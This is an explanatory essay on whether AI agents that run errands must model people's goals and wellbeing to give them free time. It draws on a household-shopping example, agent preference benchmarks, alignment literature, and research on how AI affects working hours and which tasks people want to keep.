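# Modelling human goals and wellbeing as a precondition for automating tasks for people

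## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Automation means having a machine do a task that a person would otherwise do. People have long hoped that it would give them more time to spend as they choose. With AI agents (programs built on large language models that can plan, search, buy and book on someone's behalf), that hope now extends to household errands. On one view, a machine can free people by taking over their tasks only if it has some model of what they want and of what is good for them. If this view is right, it affects how companies should build agents and how much those agents have to learn about the people they serve.

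Suppose Ana, who works full time and has a nine-year-old son, tells an AI agent to "take care of the food". The agent can see her calendar and past orders, and it can pay with her card, but she has specified almost nothing about what to order. She has about 130 euros a week for groceries, which she did not mention. Her doctor has told her to cut down on salt. Her son refuses fish and, lately, anything with visible onion. She minds waste more than repeated meals, but would have trouble saying how much more. On Sundays she enjoys cooking a long lunch for her son and her mother, so an agent that had that lunch delivered would save her more work but leave her worse off.

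Requests often leave out details that the agent needs. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate a phone, includes requests such as booking "my usual restaurant" for tomorrow. The agent has to infer some details from the user's past activity and ask for the rest. The best of seven agents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 91.6% on completing the actions but succeeded at only 47.7% of the tasks, because it fell short on the personal details. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, built 205 scenarios around requirements that users expect but never state. For instance, someone who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space does not want it to delete files that exist nowhere else. The best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. They kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so that figure is a poor guide to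 how often an agent would make such mistakes in an ordinary household.

*AcCoRD* (2026), another set of tests, covers preferences that users discover only during the interaction. The agent cannot draw these out by asking direct questions, so it has to show the user something to react to. For example, Ana may find out that she cares where her tomatoes come from when she sees that the cheap ones were shipped across an ocean.

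### The terms in Ana's case

A *task* is an activity with a result that someone wants, which another person or a machine could in principle do. Planning the week's meals is one task and the shopping is another. *Discretion* covers the choices within a task that the machine makes because the person has not settled them in advance. A dishwasher has almost none, because Ana picks the programme. The food agent has a lot, because Ana's request was so brief. It chooses the shop and the brand, and decides whether to replace the yoghurt that is out of stock or leave it off the order.

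A *goal* is a state of affairs a person is trying to bring about, and it may be several steps removed from what they request. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines goals as mental representations of desired future states. It draws on psychology for some properties of goals that complicate Ana's case. Goals form hierarchies, so dinner at seven serves the goal of eating together, which serves the goal of staying close to a boy who will soon be a teenager. Goals also conflict, since the cheapest basket may well be the saltiest. And people do not have all their goals in mind. The paper cites a 2008 study by Bond and others in which people asked to list their objectives often left out ones they later recognised as important.

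The *outcome* is everything that results from doing the task, including effects nobody mentioned. Here it includes the meals, the bill, whether the boy ever learns to cook and what Ana does with her evenings. A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another, shown by choices or stated in words. *Wellbeing* is how well a person's life is going for that person. Philosophers disagree over whether it consists of pleasant experience, satisfied desires or goods such as health and friendship. Ana's past orders show a steady preference for salted crisps over plain nuts, though the nuts would probably be better for her wellbeing.

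### What counts as a model

"Model" is the least precise word in the claim. A model of Ana's goals can be explicit, such as a formula that scores every outcome and gives the machine a score to maximise, or a written record. Molinaro and colleagues propose such a record for office work. It is a stored map of a person's goals that can be revised and that distinguishes the goals she has endorsed from those the software has only inferred.

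A model can also be implicit, a set of dispositions that a system has picked up in training. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a common method in which raters compare candidate responses, and training then makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. The resulting system can plan a child's dinner roughly as a sensible adult would, without anyone having written a rule about children and vegetables. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, of January 2026, has elements of both kinds. It is a long prose description of how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training to shape their dispositions. The company says it prefers cultivating judgement to laying down strict rules.

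Training of this kind mostly produces a model of people in general, but people differ. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and each other value came up in fewer than a quarter. A model of the average household will be right about some of what Ana wants and wrong about other things.

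How much the claim asserts depends on how broadly "model" is defined. If a model is whatever makes a machine's choices fit the person, the claim is almost true by definition. If only explicit formulas count, it is probably false, since assistants already run useful errands without them. The claim is worth debating under a definition between these two, where a machine has a model of Ana's goals to the extent that its choices would have changed appropriately if her goals had been different. Suppose a neighbour with the same budget gives the same instruction but hates cooking on Sundays. An agent that sends both households the same box has at best a model of households in general. To test for a model of wellbeing, one would change the doctor's advice, keep the shopping habits the same, and see whether the agent's choices changed appropriately.

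### Two lists of what a machine might track

In its document, Anthropic says that to be helpful with a task, Claude should attend to five things, among others. *Immediate desires* are what the person is asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally. Ana wants food in the house, but she does not want her kitchen reorganised. *Final goals* are the objectives behind the request, such as dinners that she and her son will sit down to together. *Background desiderata* are standards that a person might not mention even if asked for her final goals. Anthropic's example is a programmer who would not want the code to come back in a different programming language. Similarly, Ana would not expect the agent to switch her family to a vegan diet. *Autonomy* is her right to decide matters within her own life, so the agent may mention that the expensive olive oil strains the budget but should then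 buy it. *Wellbeing* means giving weight to her long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, without paternalism, which is overriding or steering her choices for her own good.

Six years earlier, Gabriel (2020) had set out the options more abstractly in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, asked what an AI system should be aligned with and considered six answers, most of them prompted by problems with the one before.

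| Aligned with | What Ana's agent would do | Gabriel's worry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Buy food of any kind, since she named none | Literal obedience can deliver what people asked for and did not want |
| Expressed intentions | Supply the weekday dinners she had in mind | Grasping an intention may take a full model of language and culture, and the intention may itself be mistaken |
| Revealed preferences | Reorder what her past baskets suggest she likes, crisps included | People choose things that harm them, and people with few opportunities learn to want less |
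| Informed preferences | Buy what she would choose if she were rational and knew the salt content | A rational, informed person can still have self-harming or unethical aims |
| Interest or wellbeing | Buy what is objectively best for her | Her interest does not settle what she owes to others |
| Values | Do what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that | People disagree about values and about who may choose them |

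Gabriel draws on more than one row, favouring principles that combine some direction by the user with objective limits. Anthropic likewise wants its five considerations balanced against one another. The first three mostly break down what Gabriel groups under intentions. Gabriel counts autonomy among the goods that make up wellbeing rather than giving it a separate row. The five considerations omit moral values because Anthropic deals with ethics separately and ranks it above helpfulness.

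"Values" is the hardest term to define. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises Gabriel's definition as too vague to put into practice and proposes a narrower one, in which values are the criteria people use in choosing that are not merely means to something else. Ana's wish to feed her Sunday guests well would count as a value, but her habit of shopping on Thursdays would not. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adopts Gabriel's six options and also raises the question of whose preferences and wellbeing should count. In Ana's case, the question applies to her son, who eats the food but has given no instructions.

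### The argument

With the terms in place, the claim can stand as an argument in five steps, the last of which is its conclusion.

1. Automating a task serves a person so far as it leaves them more able to pursue their own ends.
2. Whether it does so depends on the outcome and on what doing the task meant to them.
3. A machine with discretion gets the outcome right only if its choices track the person's goals. Otherwise specifying and checking use up what the machine saved.
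4. Where what people want and what is good for them part, tracking their wants is not enough.
5. So a model of both their goals and their wellbeing is a precondition for freeing people by automating such tasks.

Step 2 is needed for cases like the Sunday lunch. A delivered lunch might be better than Ana's by every measure of food and still leave her worse off, because cooking that lunch is one of the things she wants free time for. An agent that considered only results would have no reason to leave the cooking to her.

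Step 3 partly concerns how much time the person saves overall. If food used to take Ana seven hours a week, and she now spends two hours writing instructions, two checking baskets and one sending things back, she has gained two hours, however good the agent is at shopping. Molinaro and colleagues report research in which people wrote longer and more prescriptive instructions for AI systems than for human colleagues, because they expected the AI to have weaker judgement. Such distrust takes up time even when the AI would have chosen well.

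The conclusion follows less securely than the numbered steps suggest. According to steps 1 to 3, the better the agent's choices fit Ana, the more it frees her. "Precondition" suggests a threshold, but the earlier steps don't specify one. A rough model might free her a little, which may be all she wanted. There is also a gap between step 4 and the wellbeing half of step 5. Even if what Ana wants sometimes differs from what is good for her, it doesn't follow that the agent should be the one to deal with the difference. She could tell it to keep the salt down, and her health would then be one more stated goal, so the agent would need no separate view of what is good for her. Getting from step 4 to step 5 requires two further assumptions, both open to dispute: that people often fail to give such instructions, and that a machine could fill in for them without doing more harm than good.

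### Who holds which part

The usual starting point is the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) compared automatic machines to fairy-tale magic that grants wishes literally. In one tale, a man wishes for 200 pounds and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production. Wiener warned people to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

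People often repeat that line without its condition. Wiener was writing about machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that nobody can intervene once they have started. Ana can cancel an order and recover from a bad week of dinners, so the warning does not quite apply to her. In the sentence before it, which does apply, Wiener observed that when two agencies foreign to each other pursue a common purpose, and communication about that purpose is incomplete, the results will be unsatisfactory. This is step 3 without the point about costs. Gabriel adds that the machine must often choose unaided because people may be unable to direct a fast system continuously, so it has to make sound decisions by default.

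The other steps come from different sources. The hope in step 1 is old. According to an online library's summary of his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener wanted machines to release people from drudgery for more creative pursuits. The nearest source for step 2 is a remark by Anthropic that reliance is acceptable when it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. The remark is about dependence on an assistant, so applying it to a Sunday lunch extends it somewhat beyond its original subject.

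Step 4 has the most support. Gabriel argues that what is good for people can differ systematically from the preferences they reveal, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as proxies for people's values rather than as the target itself. Anderson and colleagues go further and call on companies to offer at least one opt-in mode that prioritises long-term wellbeing over immediate approval. But they limit the proposal to emotional support and everyday life guidance, and accept that training on preferences works well when success can be judged immediately, as with whether code runs. Ana can judge only part of her errand that quickly. She knows by breakfast whether the milk came, but it may take years to see how the agent's menus have affected her blood pressure.

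The argument as a whole has no known founder. The closest to a single statement of it seems to be Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. In this essay the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promises everyone an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about" and frees up time for the things they enjoy. He had already promised AI that understands our goals and helps us achieve them in an earlier letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. Both texts promote products that Meta hopes to sell or give away, so they are better evidence of what the company thinks people want to hear than of what such agents can do. The newer essay does illustrate step 2 well with an example in which Zuckerberg's agent plans a recipe for each weekend and orders the ingredients, and he and his daughter do the baking.

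Zuckerberg accepts the part of the conclusion about goals but not the part about wellbeing. He writes in the essay that there is no single objective answer to how people define the best life, so each person should decide what matters in their own. He would therefore leave Ana to judge her own wellbeing. Anthropic says its model needs to attend to both goals and wellbeing to be helpful, but it does not argue that people gain free time only if a machine models both.

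## Whether automation gives people time of their own

In step 1 of the argument, the test of automation is whether it leaves a person more able to pursue their own ends. Saving labour does not guarantee that. If an agent cuts the time Ana spends on food from seven hours a week to two, she may have the other five free in the evenings, but she may also spend them on her job or on more elaborate dinners. People have long predicted how such time would be used, mostly wrongly, and there are now a few years of data on AI.

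### Four things that free time requires

To have time of her own, Ana needs four things, none of which guarantees the others. She needs *hours* free of tasks, and enough *income* to live on and to do something with those hours. She needs *control* over the hours, so that she decides when they fall and nobody can take them back at short notice. She also needs the *ability* to use them, which takes health, skills, company and some idea of what she would like to do.

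Free hours alone did not give people time of their own in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed around 1930. Most families lost their wages and had whole days free. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel (1933) found in *Marienthal* that the men had trouble saying how they had spent those days. Villagers borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging.

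People can also have enough income but little control over their hours. A lawyer at a large firm may earn enough to live on half her salary, but the firm offers no half-time post and clients call at weekends. A freelance illustrator has control, since she decides when she works. But demand for her work may fall when clients can generate pictures themselves, a risk for freelancers that *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes. She may then have to work most evenings to earn what she used to. Ana has the ability to use free time, since she knows exactly what she would do with a free Thursday evening, but her manager can still schedule calls then.

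A food agent can save Ana hours and perhaps lower her bill slightly, but it does little to change her pay, her manager or her ability to enjoy an evening.

### From Aristotle's shuttles to Keynes's fifteen hours

In the first book of the *Politics*, Aristotle imagined shuttles that weave and plectrums that play the lyre by themselves. He wrote that if tools could do their own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others" in Benjamin Jowett's translation, craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves. Anticipating the will of others is close to what step 3 requires of a machine with discretion.

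In Social Europe's *The good life after work* (2019), Robert Skidelsky, the biographer of the economist John Maynard Keynes, treats Aristotle's passage as a vision of the future. In context, it is closer to an explanation of why Aristotle thought households needed slaves: no such tools existed. The beneficiaries he had in mind were the masters. A little later he remarks that masters who can afford it leave the management of slaves to a steward and devote themselves to philosophy or politics. Like Ana's agent, the steward saves someone hours, but the master already had the income, the control and a use for the time.

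Keynes extended the hope of free time to everyone. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he guessed that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high a century later, and that people would spread the remaining work over three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He expected people to find it difficult to use their free time well. As a warning, he pointed to the wives of well-off men, who no longer had to cook or mend because of their wealth but, he thought, had found nothing they enjoyed more.

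Incomes in Britain and the United States have grown since 1930 within the range Keynes predicted, but working hours have not fallen as far as he expected. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, put average paid work among working-age Americans at 35.2 hours a week from 2004 to 2023, more than twice the 15 hours he predicted.

Part of the explanation is that people's wants grew along with their means to satisfy them. A pay rise lets a worker afford more time off, but it also means each hour off costs her more in lost wages. Keynes expected the first effect to outweigh the second, and over the long run it has to some extent, since hours of work have fallen as incomes have risen, as Skidelsky notes. They fell by much less than Keynes expected because people took most of the gain as goods. Skidelsky partly blames advertising, arguing that people who can be induced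 to want whatever is put before them will never have enough.

Growth can't satisfy some wants. Fred Hirsch (1976), in *Social Limits to Growth*, called goods positional when their value to one person depends on how much others have. For example, if every parent works an extra five hours a week to bid for a house near the best school, prices rise but the number of houses stays the same. A parent who cuts her hours alone loses the house, so she keeps working the extra hours even if all the parents would prefer to cut back together. Keynes conceded that needs of this kind might be insatiable, but he gave them little weight.

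He also reasoned about averages, which don't show who receives the gains. Suppose a worker earns 20 euros an hour for 40 hours a week, and a machine doubles what she produces in an hour. She can halve her hours and still earn 800 euros a week only if her hourly pay doubles too. If it stays at 20 euros, she earns 400 euros for a 20-hour week, and the gain goes to the owners or to customers through lower prices. Skidelsky expects that markets left to themselves would give most of the gains from automation to the owners of technology companies and to highly educated workers.

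### What household machines did with the hours

Household machines have a mixed record of giving people more free time. They should have done so more than factory machines did, because nobody at home pays wages or takes a share of the output. Vanek (1974), in *Time Spent in Housework*, compared American surveys and found that full-time housewives did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s, when most had running water, a refrigerator and a washing machine.

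The early surveys did not cover a representative set of households, so the economist Valerie Ramey later re-estimated the series. In *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009), she found that women of prime working age spent about 6 fewer hours a week on housework and care in 1965 than in 1900, and that their time fell by about another 12 hours by 2005. Men of the same ages spent about 13 hours a week more in 2005 than in 1900. Across the whole population, time spent on this work rose slightly over the century.

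Cowan (1983), a historian of technology, explained in *More Work for Mother* why household machinery saved housewives so little time. Some inventions reduced work that other people had done. Stoves, for example, reduced the wood chopping done by men and boys but left the cooking to the housewife. Other inventions brought work back into the home. Many families had sent their washing out or paid a laundress, but with a washing machine the housewife did it herself. The car had a similar effect on shopping, since shops stopped delivering and she drove to them.

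Standards rose as well, which can cancel the time a machine saves. Suppose a load of washing takes four hours and a family does one a week. A machine that cuts this to one hour per load saves three hours a week if the family still does one load. But when clean clothes take less time, people want more of them. At four loads a week the family saves no time, and at five the housewife spends an hour more on washing than she did before the machine.

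Other people's habits keep the standard high. A fresh shirt every morning is a luxury when most children wear a shirt for three days, but once most of them change daily, a child in yesterday's shirt looks neglected, and a mother who would have been content with the old standard has to meet the new one.

Whether this counts against automation depends on why people do the extra washing. If a family enjoys clean sheets and thinks them worth the hour, the machine has helped it pursue its own ends, and step 1 is satisfied even though nobody has gained free time. If everyone washes more only because everyone else does, the hours are lost in the same way as in the bidding for houses. Researchers can't tell these reasons apart from time records, and most households probably wash more for both.

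Total leisure grew modestly. Ramey and Francis (2009), in *A Century of Work and Leisure*, estimated that Americans gained only four or five hours a week per person over the twentieth century. Aguiar and Hurst (2007), in *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, estimated that between 1965 and 2003 men gained roughly six to nine hours a week and women four to eight, depending on what counts as leisure. The men's gain came from less paid work and the women's from less housework. The least educated adults gained the most leisure, but their wages were falling behind in those years, so some of it may have been closer to the unemployment of Marienthal than to the leisure Keynes predicted.

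### Where workers' time goes when they use AI

The most careful evidence on AI comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, and compared AI chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If pay and hours would otherwise have changed in the same way for both groups, any gap that opened after the release was due to the chatbots.

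Users in Humlum and Vestergaard's study said they saved an average of 2.8% of their working time, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. Most (80%) said they spent the saved time on other job tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. Recorded hours did not change, and the researchers could rule out an average effect larger than 1% in either direction. Workers also received little of the gain as money, with an estimated 3–7% of the improvement in productivity showing up in earnings.

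An update, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), followed the records to December 2024 and again found no effect on pay or hours, this time ruling out effects above 2%. The share who put saved time into other tasks was now 85%, and the share who took it as breaks or leisure was still below 10%. Some of the new work came from using the chatbots, such as checking their output. Even teachers who had never used one reported extra work, largely monitoring and responding to their pupils' use of AI.

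The study relies on workers' own estimates of the time saved, and official records of hours could easily miss unpaid work such as answering emails in the evening. The data also end before agents that carry out whole errands came into wide use. Still, the study has records of both people who used the tools and people who did not, which most of the other research lacks.

Jiang and colleagues found that people in the United States worked longer hours if their occupations were more exposed to AI. They used the American Time Use Survey, in which about 124,000 respondents between 2004 and 2023 each accounted for one day in 15-minute steps. They estimated each occupation's exposure by having a language model compare descriptions of its tasks with the text of influential AI patents. Workers three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking worked 2.25 hours a week longer than workers a quarter of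 the way up, and about half of that difference remained when the researchers compared workers within the same occupation over time. After ChatGPT appeared, the gap associated with exposure to generative AI widened by 3.75 hours. Leisure fell, mainly time spent relaxing, socialising and travelling, and screens took up a larger share of the leisure that remained.

Wages also rose with exposure, so these workers earned more but had less free time. Working hours rose most where a few employers dominated local hiring, and where firms competed so hard for customers that most of the gain went into lower prices or better products. Jiang and colleagues also looked at the move to remote work in 2020. Among jobs that people could do from home, hours rose more in those more exposed to AI monitoring tools.

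ChatGPT is unlikely to have caused the whole 3.75 hours. The data cover only its first year, and exposure is guessed from occupation, without data on whether each respondent used a chatbot. Other changes in office work in 2023 could have produced the same pattern. The Danish ceiling of 2% comes to about 45 minutes a week, a fifth of the American estimate. Unrecorded overtime and weaker bargaining power in the United States may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

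A smaller study suggests why people with a faster tool might work longer. Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, led eight months of research at a technology company of about 200 people and published early results in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more of the day, often without being asked, according to Infobae's *Los empleados que usan IA trabajan hasta 90 minutos más por día* (2026). Ranganathan argues that AI makes extra tasks feel easy and within reach, which creates a sense of momentum, according to Investor.bg, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. This resembles the pattern Cowan described with laundry. However, the study covered only one young technology firm, and its staff might have worked longer that year anyway.

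The most widely reported figures come from ActivTrak, which sells employers software for tracking what staff do on their computers. Its analysis of 163,638 employees at 1,111 organisations from 2023 to 2025 found that the average working day got slightly shorter, from 8 hours 53 minutes to 8 hours 44 (ActivTrak, 2026). The headlines came from a subset of 10,584 people whose activity the company compared over the 180 days before and after they began using AI. Their time in email rose by 104% and in chat and messaging by 145%, and they spent no less time on any category of work. The company's head of research told *The Wall Street Journal* that the capacity AI frees up "immediately gets repurposed into doing other work" (quoted in Small, 2026, *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier*).

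ActivTrak writes that time rose by between 27% and 346% in every category, yet lists collaboration as up by only 5%. A 27% increase across all of a person's work would add over two hours to the day, so the categories presumably cover only part of that work. The company compares AI users with non-users on focused time, which fell by 9% among users and hardly changed among non-users, but not on email or chat. People often adopt new software when they change roles or their workload grows, and either would also bring them more messages. ActivTrak also sells the remedy it recommends, better visibility into how employees work.

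Its November 2026 analysis compared different people with one another, which is a weaker design. Across 9,140 employees at 467 companies between April and September, AI users had working days of 8.4 to 9.1 hours, up to 90 minutes longer than the 7.6 hours of non-users. Heavy users, with more than 45 minutes of AI a day over at least five sessions, also did 18 minutes more work outside normal hours. But their days were longer overall, and InfoCom's *ActivTrak* (2026) reports that the share of work done outside normal hours was almost the same, at 32.3% for heavy users and 31.9% for non-users.

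Every group of AI users worked at least about 50 minutes a day longer than non-users, including the light users, who spent less than ten minutes a day with AI. It is hard to see how ten minutes with a chatbot could add 50 minutes to a day. More likely, people with long days at a screen have more chances to use AI. Infobae notes that ActivTrak's own report says only that the results "may suggest" that employees fill freed capacity with more tasks.

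Random assignment gets around this problem, and there has been one large experiment. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 firms, with an AI tool offered to some of them at random. According to Infobae's summary, the 80% who took up the offer spent two hours a week less on email and worked less outside regular hours, and the researchers detected no change in the number of tasks. This is the best evidence that AI can return time to workers. But each firm gave the tool to some individuals while the job around them stayed the same. Once a whole department has it, managers and colleagues may come to expect faster replies, which an experiment on individuals would not detect.

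Some workers keep the time without telling anyone. *Your colleagues are saving so much time by using AI* (Royle, 2026) describes a survey of more than 1,000 office workers done for the video-call company Zoom. Among those who used AI, 76% said they saved at least half an hour a day, and most said they used the saved time to step away from work, for instance to run errands or exercise. Zoom sells AI tools, and its results differ greatly from the Danish ones. Both surveys rely on self-reports, but the Danish sample is much larger and representative of its occupations, so it deserves more weight.

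### AI at home

Ana's agent would work in her household, where there is less research. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Blank, Schubert and Zhang studied the browsing histories of more than 200,000 American households before and after ChatGPT's launch. In *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, Schubert writes that adopting ChatGPT led people to spend more time on what might be called leisure browsing. This seems closer to what Keynes hoped for than anything found in offices, because people finished their online chores faster and no employer claimed the time they saved.

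Browsing histories only record what happens in a browser, though, so an extra half hour of videos may be time saved on booking a holiday or time once spent on a walk or with a friend. Jiang and colleagues regard screen leisure as generally more passive and less restorative than the leisure it replaced. That is a judgement about averages, and many people enjoy screen leisure, but it raises Keynes's worry about ability again. Someone who gains 20 minutes in scattered pieces, with a phone in hand, will find it easier to scroll than to start on anything they would have chosen in advance.

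### What decides where the saved time goes

Step 1 holds up as a standard for judging automation, but the record undermines the assumption that a machine meets it simply by taking over a task. Who gets the saved time depends heavily on who has a claim on it. An employee paid by the hour or the month has already sold her working time, so an hour saved at work initially belongs to her employer. She gets it back as leisure if she can bargain for it, and *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* accordingly proposes collective bargaining, tax and competition policy as ways to turn higher productivity into shorter hours. Pay matters because people who can barely cover the rent will use any hour they gain for more paid work. Norms matter as much at home as at work, since they determine how clean a shirt has to be and how quickly someone has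 to reply.

Even if an agent had a perfect model of Ana's goals, her manager would still book calls on Thursday evenings. Step 2 of the argument is therefore incomplete. The benefit of automating a task depends not only on the outcome and on what the task meant to the person, but also on pay, employers and customs, which no model of Ana can change.

The machine does have some influence over standards. Manish Anand, who runs an engineering team at a telemedicine start-up, told *The Wall Street Journal*, in an account retold by Investor.bg, that his AI agents respond to a plan by suggesting five or six additions that he had not thought of or that were not required. An agent that handled Ana's food in this way would suggest a second vegetable, a themed week and a better packed lunch. These would all be sensible, but she would have to decide on each one. If the agent knew that she wanted a free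 Thursday evening more than a better dinner, it would choose pasta without asking her.

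## Tasks that people value doing themselves

Ana would gladly hand over the weekday shopping but not the Sunday lunch. Step 2 of the argument, about what doing a task means to a person, depends on this difference.

### Three kinds of task

People do *result-only tasks* purely for what they produce. Ana's weekday shopping is one, because she would not miss the supermarket if her cupboards were stocked without her. *Activities valued for themselves* also have results, but the person would lose something by getting the result without doing the activity. For example, people solve crosswords even though the newspaper prints the answers the next day.

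A *first-person task* produces its result only if the person does it themselves. Suppose the father of one of Ana's friends dies. A machine could write a more graceful letter of condolence than Ana could, but her friend wants a sign that Ana sat down and thought about him. Learning a language is also a first-person task. A translation program lets Ana read a Portuguese menu, but she knows no more Portuguese afterwards. These are not tasks in the sense defined earlier, because nobody else could do them even in principle. They are easy to mistake for tasks because a machine can produce something that looks like the result, such as a page of kind words.

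The three kinds of task differ in how Ana would respond to a free and perfect substitute. If she would accept it and not think about the task again, the task is result-only. If she would get the result but miss doing the task, she values the activity for itself. If the substitute could not give her what she wanted at all, it is a first-person task.

Ana's household has food tasks of all three kinds. The weekday shopping is result-only. She values the Sunday cooking for itself, and parts of it are also first-person. She is learning her mother's recipe for stuffed peppers while her mother can still correct her, and nobody can do that learning for her. The lunch is also a present for her mother. A delivered meal would feed her mother just as well, but Ana would not have made it.

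Whether someone values doing a task themselves varies between people and can change with circumstances. Ana's neighbour hates cooking on Sundays, and Ana would be grateful for a delivered lunch if she had flu. Enjoyment is an unreliable sign of which tasks people want to do themselves. Few people enjoy sitting up at night with a sick child, but many parents would refuse to let a machine do it.

### What people might lose if machines did nearly everything

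In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher welcomes the end of most paid work because he thinks such work makes many people's lives worse. But he worries that automation could also leave people with fewer opportunities for achievement. To achieve something, a person has to bring about a worthwhile result through their own effort and skill. If machines make the scientific discoveries, cure the diseases and solve the social problems, people will enjoy the results but can't take credit for them.

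In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a world where technology can do almost anything. People there would lack practical reasons for most of what they now do, including many of their leisure activities. He considers shopping, exercise, learning and bringing up children. If a recommendation system knew someone's taste better than they did, browsing for an afternoon would only lead to worse purchases, and if a pill kept people fit, they would not need to run.

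One reply is that people can choose difficulty for its own sake. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", and Danaher himself defends a future in which people devote much of their lives to games in this broad sense. Chess offers some support for this reply. It is more popular than it has been for decades, even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and today's programs are far stronger than any person. Danaher accepts that games would lack the importance of work such as curing patients, but argues that people could still develop skill and judgement through them. That may not console a retired surgeon who misses being needed.

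Care for other people is a better answer to the surgeon's complaint. Bostrom points out that some purposes depend on what others want from a particular person. If Ana's mother wants a lunch that her daughter has cooked, no machine can provide it. The same goes for keeping a promise or honouring the dead. People have to do these tasks themselves, so better machines do not reduce their number. But the tasks do depend on other people continuing to want them, and Ana's son, for example, may grow up not caring who made his lunch.

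The economist Daniel Susskind reaches a similar point by asking what paid work would remain if machines could do every useful task better than people. His *preference limits* apply where customers want a person to do the work. They may admire the craft in a hand-tailored suit, enjoy watching athletes push themselves, or want someone at a deathbed who can feel what they feel. His *moral limits* apply where people believe a human ought to do the task, such as sentencing a defendant.

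Susskind doubts that people's preference for human work will limit automation in every case. Few people would insist on a human doctor no matter how much better a machine's diagnoses became, and tastes might even shift towards things that machines make. Moral objections set a firm limit only for people who give no weight to results, since good enough results from a machine could outweigh anyone else's objection.

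His limits mostly concern the people who receive the work, while step 2 concerns the person who does it. Ana and her mother both want Ana to cook, but in other cases the two sides can conflict. A nurse may dread the night shifts that patients want a person to work, and a novelist may love writing books that readers would happily accept from a machine.

Danaher and Bostrom describe a world in which machines do nearly everything, but step 2 doesn't assume that much automation. Restaurants have offered Sunday lunch all Ana's life and she still cooks it, so having a substitute available hasn't spoiled the activity for her. Danaher and Bostrom's arguments apply more to her weekday dinners, which she doesn't enjoy making. She may take some pride in being the person who feeds her son, and that pride could fade once an agent can do it just as well.

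### What people say they would hand over

The most detailed evidence on which tasks people want to give up comes from a survey of American workers. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 workers about 844 computer tasks from 104 occupations. Workers first considered whether they enjoyed a task and whether they feared for their job. They then rated, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"), how much they would want an AI system to do the task for them if it could do it completely.

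The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. About 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and about 6% averaged 2 or less. Workers who gave a rating of at least 3 also gave reasons. They said automation would free up time for high-value work in 69% of these cases, that the task was repetitive in 47%, and that it was stressful in about a quarter. "High-value" might mean valuable to the employer or to the worker, so the first reason does not show that workers wanted the time for their own ends.

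In arts, design and media, workers wanted automation for only 17.1% of tasks. One said that AI could make their workflow less tedious but added, "No content creation." Workers like this one would accept AI's help with some parts of their job but not others, much as Ana might let an agent order the peppers but not stuff them. Many other workers also wanted to share tasks rather than give them up, and an equal partnership with the AI was the most common preference in 47 of the 104 occupations.

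Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, with a rank correlation of −0.28. On this scale, 0 means no consistent relationship, and −1 means that ranking tasks by enjoyment exactly reverses their ranking by desire for automation. Enjoyment therefore explains only a small part of what workers wanted to keep. Fear of losing the job was almost as strongly related to not wanting automation (−0.22). Experts' ratings of whether current AI could do a task were only weakly related to whether workers wanted it automated (0.17), so a developer who automates whatever is technically possible will often automate tasks that workers would rather do themselves.

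These figures are averages, sometimes over few people, and a task could average 3 because half of an occupation strongly wants to hand it off and the other half strongly wants to keep it. The workers also answered in the first five months of 2025, when few had seen an agent complete a long task. Shao and colleagues add that some may not have answered honestly because they worried about their jobs or about surveillance.

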